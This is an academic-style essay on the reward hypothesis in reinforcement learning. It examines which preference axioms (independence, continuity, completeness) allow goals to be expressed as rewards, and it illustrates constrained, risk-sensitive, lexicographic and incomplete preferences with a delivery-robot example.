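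Many people prefer A to B because A is certain, and D to C because the chances of winning are nearly equal and D's prize is five times larger. Together, these preferences violate independence. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D. With u(0) = 0 and u(5) = 1, preferring A to B means that 0.11u(1) is above 0.10, and preferring D to C means that it is below 0.10.

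Leonard Savage, one of the axiom's main defenders, at first chose A and D. He reversed his second choice after listing the prize for each ticket.

Others defend both preferences. Someone who chooses B and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain million, and she will blame herself. Someone who draws ticket 1 under D would probably have won nothing anyway. If this difference matters to her, then "nothing, after giving up a sure million" and "nothing" are different outcomes. Options B and D then have different outcomes on ticket 1, so her choices are consistent with independence.

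If this reply lets us divide outcomes as finely as we like, every pattern of choices satisfies the axiom, just as every goal has a Markov reward once the state is the whole history. In 1991 the philosopher John Broome proposed dividing two outcomes only when it is rational to prefer one to the other. The axiom then still rules out some choices, but the argument becomes one about which feelings it is rational to have. The theorem also requires a ranking of every lottery over the new outcomes, including one that gives "nothing, after giving up a sure million" for certain, even though nobody would choose a certain nothing over a sure million.

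### A fair toss

Peter Diamond raised a different objection in 1967, to John Harsanyi's use of the same axioms for society as a whole. Suppose the delivery robot has one umbrella left, and Ann and Ben need it equally. Let a be the outcome in which Ann gets it and b the one in which Ben does, with a ~ b. By independence, ½a + ½b is as good as ½b + ½b, which is b. So tossing a coin is no better than giving the umbrella to Ben. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Ann a chance. He accepted the axiom for an individual, who may care only about outcomes, but not for a society, where the way decisions are made also matters.

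Again, the designer can describe the outcomes more finely. Let s be the transition in which the robot tosses a coin in front of both people. She can value a and b at 5 but s·a and s·b at 6, and her ranking then satisfies independence.

If she gives a reward of 1 for every toss and doesn't discount later rewards, the robot will keep tossing. She should give the reward at the handover, and only if the robot tossed the coin and followed the result, so the state needs an extra entry to record this. A robot that makes a random choice inside its own program also produces the lottery ½a + ½b, but no history contains a toss, so the robot gets no extra reward for its fair procedure.

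A loaded coin causes a deeper problem. If the coin always lands in Ann's favour, the history is still s·a, with utility 6. A fair toss is fair because the coin could have landed the other way, but a history records only what happened. To tell the two cases apart, the designer would have to include the coin's probabilities in the description of the outcome. Her utility would then depend on facts about the environment, as it did for the fire door that might lock behind the robot.

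### A limit on an average

Limits on expected values violate the independence axiom regardless of anyone's feelings. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, discusses decision processes in which the agent maximizes the expected sum of one reward function while keeping the expected sums of the others above given thresholds. He thinks most problems are easiest to specify with more than one objective. For example, a self-driving car's software has to balance safety, efficiency and comfort.

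Suppose that r₁ counts the robot's deliveries and r₂ is the electricity it saves compared with its daily budget, in kilowatt-hours. The designer wants as many deliveries as possible, provided that the expected r₂ is at least 0. Any lottery that meets this limit ranks above any that doesn't. She considers three plans:

| Plan | Expected r₁ | Expected r₂ | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | yes |
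| Y | 10 | −1 | no |
| Z | 0 | 1 | yes |
| ½X + ½Z | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| ½Y + ½Z | 5 | 0 | yes |

X is better than Y because Y exceeds the budget. Mixing each half-and-half with Z reverses the order, because both mixtures stay within the budget and the one with Y delivers ten times as much. This reversal violates independence. Constrained goals can also violate continuity.

A limit that applies to each history separately would avoid this problem. If any day over budget has a utility of −100, Y is worth −100 and its mixture with Z is worth −50, so both rank below their alternatives. For electricity, the designer could also treat a whole month as one history and limit the month's actual total. A rule that the chance of a collision must be below one in a million is harder to restate in this way, because a fleet that has had no collisions may still have broken it.

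Szepesvári gives an example in which the limit affects the best policy as well as the ranking. An agent starts on the left with probability 0.75 and on the right otherwise, and only the first step counts. On the left, it can stay, which earns 0 under both rewards, or move right, which earns 1 under the main reward and −1 under the second. On the right, it earns 1 under both. If it moves from the left with probability q, its expected rewards are

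0.25 + 0.75q and 0.25 − 0.75q.

The second must be at least 0, so the best q is 1/3, which gives a main reward of 0.5. Never moving gives only 0.25, and always moving breaks the limit. The best policy is random, and no Markov reward can make a random policy strictly best.

If the two rewards are added together with a weight λ on the second, no choice of λ solves the problem. Moving earns 1 − λ and staying earns 0, so the agent always moves when λ is below 1 and never moves when λ is above 1. At λ = 1 all values of q are equally good, including those that break the limit. Szepesvári calls the belief that the right weight solves the problem the "scalarization fallacy".

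He addresses this by adjusting the weight during learning, raising it while the agent breaks the limit and lowering it otherwise. The weight has to change faster than the policy. In his simulation with one state and two actions, the policy then settled slowly on the right mixture, but when the policy changed faster than the weight, it kept swinging between the two pure choices. He concludes that the reward hypothesis is too limiting for problems with constraints, but that methods for a single reward are still worth developing because they can be used as parts of methods for several rewards.

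A designer may want to avoid random behaviour because it is hard to explain to the people it affects. But checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. The proof uses the problem of finding a route that visits every place once and returns to the start (a Hamiltonian cycle). If the agent earns 1 whenever it leaves the start, with a constant discount γ, a deterministic policy follows such a route through N places exactly when its value is 1/(1 − γᴺ), and two constraints, an upper and a lower bound, can require that value.

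Constrained problems belong to a larger class in which the goal is a convex function of how often the agent takes each action in each state. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a reward that depends only on the state and action cannot, in general, express these goals.

### Branches that did not happen

In the two-state example, the best policy depends on where the agent might have started, even if it did not start there. If it is certain to start on the left, it cannot move at all without breaking the limit. If it had a 25 per cent chance of starting on the right but started on the left, it should move one time in three.

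Bowling and colleagues propose a condition that excludes this, which they call *sequential consistency*. For a lottery C and a history h, let C[h→A] be the lottery that results from replacing everything that follows h in C with A. The condition is that, for all A, B, C and h,

h·A ≻ h·B if and only if C[h→A] ≻ C[h→B].

Under this condition, the best way to continue after h is the same whether h is certain or only possible. Their statement should also require that h have some chance of occurring in C, since otherwise the two lotteries on the right are identical. Independence implies the condition because, if h has probability q in C, then C[h→A] is q(h·A) + (1−q)D, where D is the rest of C, and replacing A with B changes only the first term.

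Constrained goals violate the independence axiom. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the robot gets plan Z or a choice between plans X and Y. Before the toss, the designer wants the robot to choose Y if the choice arises, because ½Y + ½Z is the best lottery available. If the robot is certain to face the choice, she wants it to choose X.

Sequential consistency is closer to independence than Bowling and colleagues suggest when they write that one may reject independence, but that sequential consistency seems much harder to reject. It is independence restricted to lotteries that share a beginning and are mixed with lotteries that begin differently. Someone who rejects independence because she cares about what might have happened instead has the same reason to reject sequential consistency. In Allais's example, suppose the shared beginning is the news that the chooser's ticket is one of the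 first eleven, which leaves her to choose between a certain million and a 10/11 chance of five million. Either choice conflicts with one of her two original preferences.

### Subtracting the variance

A common way to express caution is to rank lotteries by the mean of the return minus λ times its variance, for some positive λ. Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. With even chances, there are two sensible policies:

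- Always take the 1. The return is 1 or 2, with mean 1.5 and variance 0.25, for a value of 1.5 − 0.25λ.
- Offset the first reward by taking 1 after a 0, and 0 after a 1. The return is always 1, for a value of 1.

Offsetting is better when λ is above 2. A policy that doesn't remember the first reward can't offset, so no Markov reward produces the best behaviour here. Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to temporal γ-indifference and suggest adding the missing information to the state.

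That condition fails under a variance penalty. If A and B have equal means but different variances, the two sides of the condition are equally good only if γ(t) = 1. But suppose that t earns 1 and the two futures are sure returns of 1 and 0. Then γ(t) = 1 requires an even chance of 2 or 0 to be as good as a sure 1, and the variance penalty makes the gamble worse.

Independence fails as well. At λ = 2 a sure return of 1 has the value 1, and so does an even chance of 1 or 2. Now mix each half-and-half with a sure 2:

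- The first mixture is an even chance of 1 or 2, with value 1.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 1.
- The second is a 25 per cent chance of 1 and a 75 per cent chance of 2, with value 1.75 − 2 × 0.1875 = 1.375.

Two equally good lotteries have become unequal after the same mixing.

Memorylessness still holds, because putting a fixed reward before two lotteries adds the same amount to both means and doesn't change the variances. If the first reward is certain to be 1, the agent should take the second 1 too, since a sure 2 beats a sure 1. It gives up the second 1 only because the first reward might have been 0. Adding the first reward to the state lets the agent carry out the offsetting policy, and a reward for matching that policy's actions can make it optimal. But no reward function reproduces the full ranking, even with the whole history in the state.

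The ranking also has a fault unrelated to learning. For λ above 2, it places a sure 1 above an even chance of 1 or 2, although the gamble never gives less than 1. Someone designing a cautious robot does not usually want it to turn down a reward because it has already been lucky.

### Caution that the axioms allow

Exponential utility expresses caution without violating any of the four axioms. Let G be the undiscounted return and a a positive number, and set

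u = (1 − e^(−aG))/a.

If a history starts with t, then G is r(t) plus the return of the rest, h. Substituting this gives

u(t·h) = (1 − e^(−a·r(t)))/a + e^(−a·r(t)) u(h).

This is the formula for a memoryless ranking. The first term is a Markov reward, and the multiplier is e^(−a·r(t)), which is below 1 when r(t) is positive and above 1 when it is negative.

To keep the numbers simple, let e^(−a) = ½ and rescale utility so that u = 1 − 2^(−G). Suppose a delivery adds 1 to the return and a charge subtracts 1. A delivery then has a reward of ½ and a multiplier of ½, and a charge has a reward of −1 and a multiplier of 2. A delivery followed by a charge is worth ½ + ½ × (−1) = 0, and a charge followed by a delivery is worth −1 + 2 × ½ = 0. Both values should be 0 because both returns are 0.

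This designer prefers a sure 1, worth 0.5, to an even chance of 0 or 2, worth 0.375. But she prefers an even chance of 1 or 2, worth 0.625, to the sure 1, so she never turns down a free reward. Her multipliers make the agent more sensitive to everything that follows a loss and less sensitive to everything that follows a gain, and they have nothing to do with impatience.

The Markov reward theorem limits γ(t) to at most 1, so it excludes this goal whenever some reward is negative, but the memorylessness condition of 2022 allows it.

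As with Pitis's agent on the high path, a multiplier above 1 on a step that can repeat is safe only if its product with the chance of continuing stays below 1. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, which gives a multiplier of 2, and the task continues with probability 0.6. The product is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so the expected utility is minus infinity, although the expected total reward is −2.5. *General non-linear Bellman equations* (van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues, 2019) studies learning rules in which a state's value may be a nonlinear function of the next value. Repeated updating converges if the slope of that function never exceeds some number below 1. Here the slope after a reward of −1 is 2, so this guarantee does not apply.

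### Which goals allow planning backwards?

Reinforcement learning relies on dynamic programming, which solves a task from the last step backwards and chooses the best action in each state without looking at the past. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) ask which functions of the return this method can maximize in every undiscounted MDP with a fixed number of steps. To give the method the best chance, they let it keep the whole distribution of the future return in each state, as *distributional* reinforcement learning does, rather than only the mean.

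They prove that a function can pass this test only if it has two properties. The first is a form of independence, which is needed because the next state is random and the agent has to choose well in each possible next state separately. The second is that adding the same sure amount to two lotteries never reverses their order, which is needed because the agent chooses without knowing how much it has already collected.

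Among continuous functions, only the mean and the exponential utilities have both. Independence and continuity first yield an expected utility f. Since adding a sure amount c keeps the ranking, f(x + c) and f(x) are two utilities for the same ranking, so

f(x + c) = α(c) + κ(c)f(x), with κ(c) > 0.

Adding c and then d must have the same effect as adding c + d at once, so κ(c + d) = κ(c)κ(d), and therefore κ(c) = e^(λc) for some constant λ. If λ is 0, f is a straight line, and otherwise it is an exponential curve. The argument for memoryless rankings is the same, with a transition in place of the sum of money.

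Other goals fail for different reasons:

| Quantity to maximize | Independence | Same order after adding a sure amount |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | yes | yes |
| Exponential utility | yes | yes |
| Chance of a return of at least 10 | yes | no |
| Mean minus λ × variance | no | yes |
| Median return | no | yes |
| Average of the worst tenth of returns | no | yes |

Keeping the whole distribution of returns therefore does not let an agent plan exactly for any more goals. Marthe and colleagues point out that evaluating a given policy is easier. Matthew Sobel showed in 1982 how to compute the variance of a policy's return by working backwards, but this does not provide a way to find the policy with the best trade-off between mean and variance.

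### Adding the reward so far to the state

To maximize the chance of a return of at least 10, a robot needs to know its running total. In 2011, Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott proposed adding a single number of this kind to the state. Without discounting, the number is the running total c. Any expected utility f of the return can then be expressed with the reward f(c + r) − f(c), which depends only on the latest step and c. The general utility-difference reward is always available too, but it may depend on the whole history.

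Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, develop the idea for discounted tasks. They call the extra number the *stock*, and after each reward r it changes from c to (c + r)/γ. With γ = ½ and an initial stock of 0, rewards of 8 and 4 bring it to 16 and then to 40. If the return from then on is G, the return from the start is

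8 + ½ × 4 + ¼G = ¼(40 + G).

The robot can therefore judge its options by 40 + G, whatever happened earlier, as long as multiplying all returns by the same positive number does not change the designer's ranking.

The initial stock can be chosen to set a target. A robot that starts with a stock of −10 and tries to keep the stock plus the future return close to 0 is aiming for a return of 10. Ávila Pires and colleagues built a learning program on this principle and trained it on the video game Pong, where one trained agent could reach a range of scores depending on the initial stock. They also show that, once the state includes the stock, keeping the whole distribution does allow an agent to optimize goals that ordinary dynamic programming cannot.

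The stock can even help with goals that violate independence. The average of the worst tenth of returns, a standard measure of risk in finance, is the largest value over all numbers k of

k + 10 × E[min(G − k, 0)].

For the best k, the robot only has to keep its expected shortfall below k small, which it can do with an initial stock of −k. The variance works the same way, because it is the smallest value of E[(G − k)²] over all k. The mean minus λ times the variance is therefore the largest value over k of

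E[G − λ(G − k)²].

For each fixed k, this is an expected utility and satisfies the axioms, but the best k depends on the environment. In the example with two rewards and λ = 3, the best k is 1, and the robot turns down the second reward of 1. If the first reward is certain to be 1, the best k is 2, and the robot takes both. The designer has a different utility function for each building, so she cannot write her goal as a reward until she knows where the robot will work.

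### Hammond's argument and Machina's reply

The main argument that a rational person must accept independence concerns choices over time, and Peter Hammond gave a full version in 1988. He assumes that only consequences matter to a choice, and that a person behaves in any later part of a problem as she would if that part were the whole problem. Together these assumptions imply independence.

The designer with the electricity limit shows what can go wrong without independence. Before the coin toss, she wants the robot to choose Y. If the coin gives it the choice between X and Y, and she then applies her ranking afresh, she wants X. Foreseeing this, she would give something up in advance to remove X from the robot's options. A person who satisfies independence never has to give anything up to restrict her later choices.

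Mark Machina replied in 1989 that critics of independence reject Hammond's second assumption. Someone who cares about the other branches has no reason to treat the rest of the problem as a new one. She took the risk that the coin would land the other way, and it is still part of her situation after the coin has landed. If she keeps ranking her options as parts of the original lottery, she still wants Y, carries out her plan and never pays to commit herself in advance.

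His example is a mother with one treat and two children. She is indifferent between giving it to her daughter and giving it to her son, but prefers tossing a coin to either. The coin favours the daughter. The son argues that, since his mother prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat, she should toss again. She refuses, because he has had his chance.

Few people would call the mother irrational, and her case shows what sequential consistency leaves out. Bowling and colleagues represent the passing of time as the past becoming certain. After the toss, the mother faces a history in which the coin has certainly favoured her daughter. She would face the same lottery with a loaded coin, and in that case she would want a fair toss. Her ranking therefore violates sequential consistency, although she keeps to her plan.

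Machina's solution is harder to apply to a machine. A robot that follows it must track every branch it might have taken, with its probability, and a robot that learns by trial and error usually does not know those probabilities. The designer also has to decide when the original lottery began. If the electricity limit applies to expected use from this morning on, and the robot could have had plan Z this morning but did not, it may choose Y now. If the limit applies from noon, after the coin has landed, it must choose X. The starting point makes no difference under independence.

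A designer who selects a complete policy once, before she switches the robot on, avoids most of this. She compares whole lotteries, and the robot in the two-state example moves one time in three, as its policy specifies. She only has to prevent the robot from replanning halfway with the same limit applied from that point. Most reinforcement learning methods replan at every step, since they estimate the value of each state as though the task began there, so they need independence even if the designer does not.

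## Absolute priorities and incomparable goals (1954–2026)

A designer can accept independence and still have a goal that no reward function expresses. If she would not risk an accident for any number of deliveries, however small the risk, she violates continuity. If she has no view about how some outcomes compare, she violates completeness. Economists worked out in 1954 and 1962 how much of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still holds in each case, and reinforcement learning researchers have recently taken up both results.

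### Why "safety first" has no break-even point

Let x be the transition in which the robot knocks a visitor down the stairs. Suppose the designer always prefers the lottery with the smaller chance of x, and uses her old utilities only when the chances are equal. She ranks dd above cd, and cd above x. Continuity then requires some p at which a lottery with chance p of dd and x otherwise is as good as cd. No such p exists, because the lottery is better than cd at p = 1, where it is just dd, and worse at every smaller p, where it carries a risk of x that cd does not.

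A limit on an average can leave the same gap. For the designer with the electricity budget, suppose three plans have expected deliveries and expected savings of A = (2, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, −1). She prefers A to B, and B to C because C breaks the limit. Any mixture of A and C with some chance of C also breaks the limit and ranks below B, so there is again no break-even point. The gap arises because A saves no electricity to offset C's overuse. If A were (2, 1), an even chance of A or C would give (1, 0), exactly as good as B.

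A limit is a different goal from an absolute priority. Once the robot is within its budget, the designer with the limit doesn't care about further savings. A designer who gave saving electricity absolute priority would prefer (0, 1) to (100, 0.9), and her robot would hardly move. A limit on an average also violates independence, whereas the safety-first ranking satisfies it. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one shrinks the difference in their accident chances but can't reverse it, and if that difference is zero, the ranking depends on the ordinary utilities as usual.

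### Hausner's theorem (1954)

Melvin Hausner proved that preferences satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence can be represented by a utility, provided that the utility may be a vector instead of a single number. The designer takes the expected value of each entry and compares the resulting vectors in dictionary order, so a later entry counts only if all the entries before it tie. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already mentioned such a utility in the appendix to their book.

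Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, sketch a proof for finitely many outcomes that shows where the levels come from. With the three outcomes x, cd and dd, each lottery is a point in a plane, with the chance of x on the horizontal axis and the chance of dd on the vertical axis. Arrows run from each lottery to every better one. For the safety-first designer, they point in any leftward direction or straight up.

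An ordinary utility exists if some straight line has all these arrows strictly on one side. The vertical line almost works, but the upward arrows lie on it. Tilting the line puts them on the correct side but leaves other arrows, which point slightly left and steeply down, on the wrong side. Those arrows represent a little less risk in exchange for far fewer deliveries, so tilting the line means that enough extra deliveries could make up for a higher risk of an accident. The proof instead keeps the vertical line, which gives the top entry, and repeats the argument for the arrows that lie on it. Each round reduces the dimension by at least one, so n outcomes never need more than n − 1 levels.

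*A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) instead derives the hierarchy from gaps between outcomes, with each class of gaps forming one level. The gaps between cd and dd and between c and d belong to the same class because some finite odds balance one against the other. The gap between x and cd belongs to a higher class because no odds balance it against either of those gaps.

The preferences determine the utilities less fully here than in the ordinary theorem. One can choose each entry's zero and unit freely and also add any multiple of a higher entry to a lower one. Adding a thousand times the safety entry to the delivery entry changes no ranking, since the delivery entry matters only between lotteries that are equally safe.

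Blume and colleagues also describe how John Chipman used such utilities for investors who want to avoid ruin. The top entry is 0 for bankruptcy and 1 otherwise, and the lower entry is wealth, so the investor first minimizes the chance of bankruptcy and then maximizes expected wealth. If the top entry is instead 1 when wealth reaches some target and 0 otherwise, the investor may sensibly buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Unlike a limit on an average, these rules satisfy independence, because each outcome either meets the condition or fails it.

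### A reward with two entries

Shakerinava and colleagues turned the safety-first ranking into a reward in 2025. They assume one unsafe outcome, which here is x. The designer always prefers the lottery with the better chance of avoiding it, and her ranking of safe lotteries satisfies all four classical axioms. A lottery that is safe with probability α, and has ordinary utility v when it is safe, then has the utility

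(α − 1, αv).

The safety entry is minus the chance of an accident. Adding memorylessness, in the version that allows terminal events, gives a rule for building up utilities one transition at a time. If h has the utility (u₁, u₂) and t is neither an accident nor terminal, then

u(t·h) = (u₁, (1 + u₁) r(t) + γ(t)u₂).

An accident has utility (−1, 0), and nothing after it matters. The factor 1 + u₁ is the chance that no accident follows t, since the robot keeps the reward for t only if there is no later accident.

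With the usual rewards and multipliers, r(d) = 8 and γ(d) = ½. Suppose that after one delivery the robot tries another, which succeeds with probability 0.99 and otherwise ends in an accident. The second attempt has the utility (−0.01, 7.92). The whole plan has a safety entry of −0.01 and a delivery entry of 0.99 × 8 + ½ × 7.92 = 11.88, which is 99 per cent of the 12 for dd. Charging twice has the utility (0, −4), and the designer prefers it because its safety entry is higher.

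In the general theorem, the multiplier is a matrix:

u(t·h) = r(t) + Γ(t)u(h),

where r(t) is now a vector. For a safe step in the two-entry model, r(t) is (0, r(t)) and Γ(t) has the rows (1, 0) and (r(t), γ(t)). The matrix comes from the same argument as the ordinary multiplier, except that two vector utilities for one ranking can differ by a shift and by a matrix that has positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros above it. The zero in the top row stops deliveries from ever buying safety. The 1 beside it means that an accident in a year counts as much as an accident tomorrow, and no preference of the designer's can change that, because every history is either safe or unsafe and a safe step in front leaves it so.

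The model treats all accidents alike, so a robot that cannot avoid hitting one visitor has no reason to avoid hitting the next. The general form can distinguish between hurting one person and hurting several, for instance with a safety entry that decreases by 1 for each person hurt while the task continues.

### Planning with priorities

An agent with such a goal can still plan backwards. In each state, it finds the best attainable value of the top entry, discards the actions that fall short of it, and uses the next entry to choose among the rest. Shakerinava and colleagues use this procedure to obtain a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting point. A goal that sets a limit on an average does not guarantee either property.

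Their proof assumes that every number on the diagonal of Γ is below 1. In their own safety model, the number for safety is exactly 1, so the theorem does not cover the case that motivated it. The conclusion still holds there if each γ(t) is below 1. Let m(s) be the lowest attainable chance of an accident from state s, with m = 1 once an accident has happened. If the robot only takes actions that keep the expected value of m unchanged, then after any number of steps the chance that an accident has happened is at most m(s). All such actions are therefore equally safe in the long run, and the robot can choose among them by the delivery entry alone. The argument fails when the top priority is to achieve something rather than avoid it. If the top priority were to deliver one parcel eventually, waiting would always keep the best attainable chance at 1, but a robot that waited forever would never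 deliver.

The existence of optimal policies thus doesn't depend on continuity. Jonathan Colaço Carr, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup had reached a similar conclusion without rewards in their paper on optimal policies, which replaces independence with a slightly weaker consistency condition. In their setting, the environment may hide its state and depend on the whole past, and the designer supplies only a ranking of lotteries. With a fixed number of steps, the agent can again plan backwards, choosing an action for each possible history. Consistency ensures that a better continuation never makes the whole plan worse. Because the procedure compares lotteries without computing numerical values, it handles a strict priority as easily as an ordinary utility, though the number of histories it must consider grows very quickly with the number of steps.

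How much does an absolute priority change in practice? Shakerinava and colleagues compare it with a penalty and with a limit, for an agent that can shorten its path by crossing a dangerous area. Suppose the robot has three routes:

| Route | Chance of an accident | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Atrium | 3% | 10 |
| Balcony | 1% | 12 |
| Basement | 0 | 20 |

With a penalty of λ minutes for each percentage point of risk, the atrium is best for λ below 1, the balcony for λ between 1 and 8, and the basement for λ above 8. Risk limits of 3, 1 and 0 per cent select the same three routes in that order. Absolute priority always selects the basement.

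In this building, a penalty of 10 leads to the same choice as an absolute priority. In another, where the basement route takes 200 minutes, the penalty would have to exceed 188. For any finite list of plans, some penalty is large enough, but no single penalty works for every building. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a simple scalar reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed. If the basement is closed, a limit of zero leaves the robot with no permissible route, while under an absolute priority it takes the balcony route.

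### How many levels?

The general theorem in the preprint by Shakerinava and colleagues states that a finite number of entries is always enough. The proof takes this number from Hausner's theorem. But even a robot with one possible transition has infinitely many histories, and Blume and colleagues warn that infinitely many outcomes may require infinitely many levels unless an added axiom rules this out. Hausner and Wendel supplied the mathematics for that case in *Ordered vector spaces* (1952).

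A small example shows that the warning applies. Let e be the only transition, and suppose each repetition matters infinitely less than the one before. The designer compares two lotteries by the chance of at least one e, then by the chance of at least two, and so on. Her ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies independence. It is also memoryless, because putting e in front of both lotteries makes the first comparison a tie and moves all the others down one place. If reward vectors with d entries could represent this ranking, the first nonzero entry of each repetition's gain would come later than that of the previous gain, and after d repetitions no entry would be left. So no finite d works, and the theorem needs a further assumption.

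The two-entry safety result is unaffected because its assumptions fix the number of levels. The version with temporal γ-indifference and a single positive discount is also unaffected. In that version, each repetition adds exactly γ times as much as the last, so it can't matter infinitely less than the last. Every utility is a combination of the reward vectors for single transitions, so m transitions never need more than m levels.

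### Is an absolute priority reasonable?

A designer who gives safety absolute priority must prefer a robot that never moves to one that delivers medicine to a whole hospital for a year with a one-in-a-billion chance of an accident, though nobody runs a hospital on that principle. Even standing still carries some risk, since a visitor may trip over the robot, so it would spend its effort comparing minute risks. Deliveries would hardly ever affect what the robot does, because they matter only when two plans carry exactly the same risk, which almost never happens.

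A very large finite penalty avoids this. If an accident is as bad as a billion deliveries are good, the robot refuses any risk above about one in a billion for a single delivery and accepts smaller ones. An absolute priority adds only the refusal of risks too small for anyone to estimate. I think this settles the matter in favour of continuity for physical accidents.

An absolute priority is easier to justify when a condition can hold exactly or when ties are common. For example, a robot with no mechanism for opening a door is certain not to open it, and ties are common when a designer wants the shortest route and, among equally short routes, the quietest. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest that an absolute priority could be used to keep an AI system confined to a sandbox, but they also say that goals nobody would trade off may be uncommon in practice.

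Engineers sometimes loosen the priority. *Multiobjective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015) introduced slack variables, which let the agent give up a little of a higher objective to improve a lower one. Slack removes the extreme behaviour, but it can lead to choices that no ranking of the plans, numerical or not, would produce. Suppose the robot considers every plan within one percentage point of the safest available and picks the most productive of them. Plans with risks of 0, 0.8 and 1.6 per cent deliver 1, 2 and 3 parcels. Given all three, the robot picks the plan that delivers two parcels. If the riskless plan becomes unavailable, it switches to the plan that delivers three, although that plan was available before.

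*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, gives learning algorithms with convergence proofs for strict priorities, where an agent maximizes one reward and then, subject to that, the next. In *LexiSafe*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to learning from a fixed set of recorded data, for settings where accidents during learning are unacceptable. They argue that methods that balance safety against reward often lack the structure to stop the learned behaviour from drifting away from safety. Risk estimates from recorded data have a margin of error, however, so a strict priority again depends on when two estimates count as equal.

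### Indifference and having no preference

Completeness fails in a different way. Suppose the robot can either keep a log of everyone who enters the building (L), which helps the guards, or keep no log (N), which protects visitors' privacy. The designer considers both and can't say which is better. Let N⁺ be N with one extra parcel delivered.

If she were indifferent between L and N, then N⁺ would have to be better than L, because it is better than something exactly as good as L. But one parcel doesn't settle a conflict between security and privacy, and she still can't say whether N⁺ or L is better. So she has no preference between L and N, not even indifference. The example alone cannot rule out, however, that she has a preference she hasn't worked out yet.

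The philosopher Ruth Chang, whom both Bowling and colleagues and Abel and colleagues cite on this question, points out that things can be compared only in some respect. A stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but it cannot simply be greater. A designer can sometimes make outcomes comparable by specifying the respect. For example, "Which outcome is better for a bank?" may have an answer even when "Which outcome is better?" does not.

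Robert Aumann developed a theory of utility without completeness in 1962. He showed that, for finitely many outcomes, the remaining axioms, with continuity suitably weakened, still guarantee a utility u for which A ≻ B implies u(A) > u(B), and A ~ B implies u(A) = u(B). The converses need not hold. If u(A) > u(B), the designer may prefer A or may find the two incomparable.

Later economists recovered an exact representation by using a set of utilities. She finds A at least as good as B if and only if every utility in the set gives A at least as high an expected value. For the log, two utilities are enough, one for security and one for privacy:

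| Outcome | Security | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| L: keep a log | 10 | 2 |
| N: keep no log | 3 | 9 |
| N⁺: no log, one more parcel | 4 | 10 |
| M: keep a log for one day | 6 | 5 |
| Even chance of L or N | 6.5 | 5.5 |

N⁺ is better than N in both respects, but the designer cannot rank either one against L. She also cannot rank M against L or N, but she ranks M below a coin toss between L and N.

Temporal γ-indifference fits this theory without any change. It states an indifference, so it has to hold for every utility in the set. The short derivation from the Markov reward theorem then gives, for each utility uᵢ with uᵢ(ε) = 0,

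uᵢ(t·h) = rᵢ(t) + γ(t)uᵢ(h).

The designer's goal becomes several Markov rewards with one shared discount. If security and privacy had different discounts, the fifth axiom would fail, much as it does for Pitis's agent that divides its days between work and play.

### Three ways to use several rewards

The axiom that a vector of rewards violates depends on how the designer compares vectors. For example, plans J, K and Q might have expected returns of (3, 1), (2, 5) and (2, 4).

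| Rule for comparing the vectors | Result | Axiom that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Add the entries | K, then Q, then J | none |
| Strict priority for the left entry | J, then K, then Q | continuity |
| Better only if no worse on either entry | K above Q, J unranked | completeness |
| Acceptable if both entries are at least 2 | K and Q acceptable, J not | independence |

The last rule breaks independence because J and its mirror image (1, 3) are both unacceptable, but an even chance of each averages (2, 2), which is acceptable. Miura's theorem on sets of acceptable policies uses this rule, and Abel and colleagues cite the theorem as proof that vector rewards are strictly more expressive than scalar ones. They are, but part of the extra expressiveness comes from the rule, since adding the entries instead would turn the vector back into a scalar.

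### Two critiques of the axioms

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues want the field to stop modelling environments while neglecting agents, and to stop treating learning as a search for a final solution. They say the reward hypothesis hardly deserves to be called a dogma, and only ask researchers to be aware of its limits. They dispute two of its axioms. Against completeness, they cite Chang and Aumann, and give the example of a walk on the beach and a breakfast, which seem to have no common measure of value. Against independence, they cite Allais.

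The breakfast example is weaker than the conflict between security and privacy. Most people can choose between a walk and breakfast, and the theorem derives a common scale from such choices, so completeness doesn't require one in advance. The claim that independence excludes risk-sensitive goals is also too broad, since exponential utility can represent risk aversion and satisfies the axiom.

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025, revised 2026), Hamidi and Deacon examine the same three habits from a biological standpoint. They argue that the hypothesis's axioms fail for living things, though they do not contest the hypothesis "on its own terms". They dispute completeness for an organism's ultimate goal, which is to persist and reproduce. Grass and grasshoppers survive in different ways, and nothing makes one a better solution than the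 other. For goals such as finding food or keeping warm, Hamidi and Deacon dispute independence and continuity. An animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death within a set limit faces a constraint on an expected value, and such constraints can violate both axioms.

Their argument misapplies the completeness axiom, which concerns how one holder of a goal ranks outcomes. Nobody's goal requires ranking grass against grasshoppers. Survival as a pass-or-fail test gives a complete ranking, in which all outcomes with survival are tied and rank above all fatal ones, and a reward of 1 for surviving expresses it. Their deeper claim is that evolution has no fixed objective. If so, the axioms have no preference relation to describe, which is a reason to doubt that evolution has a goal in Sutton's sense.

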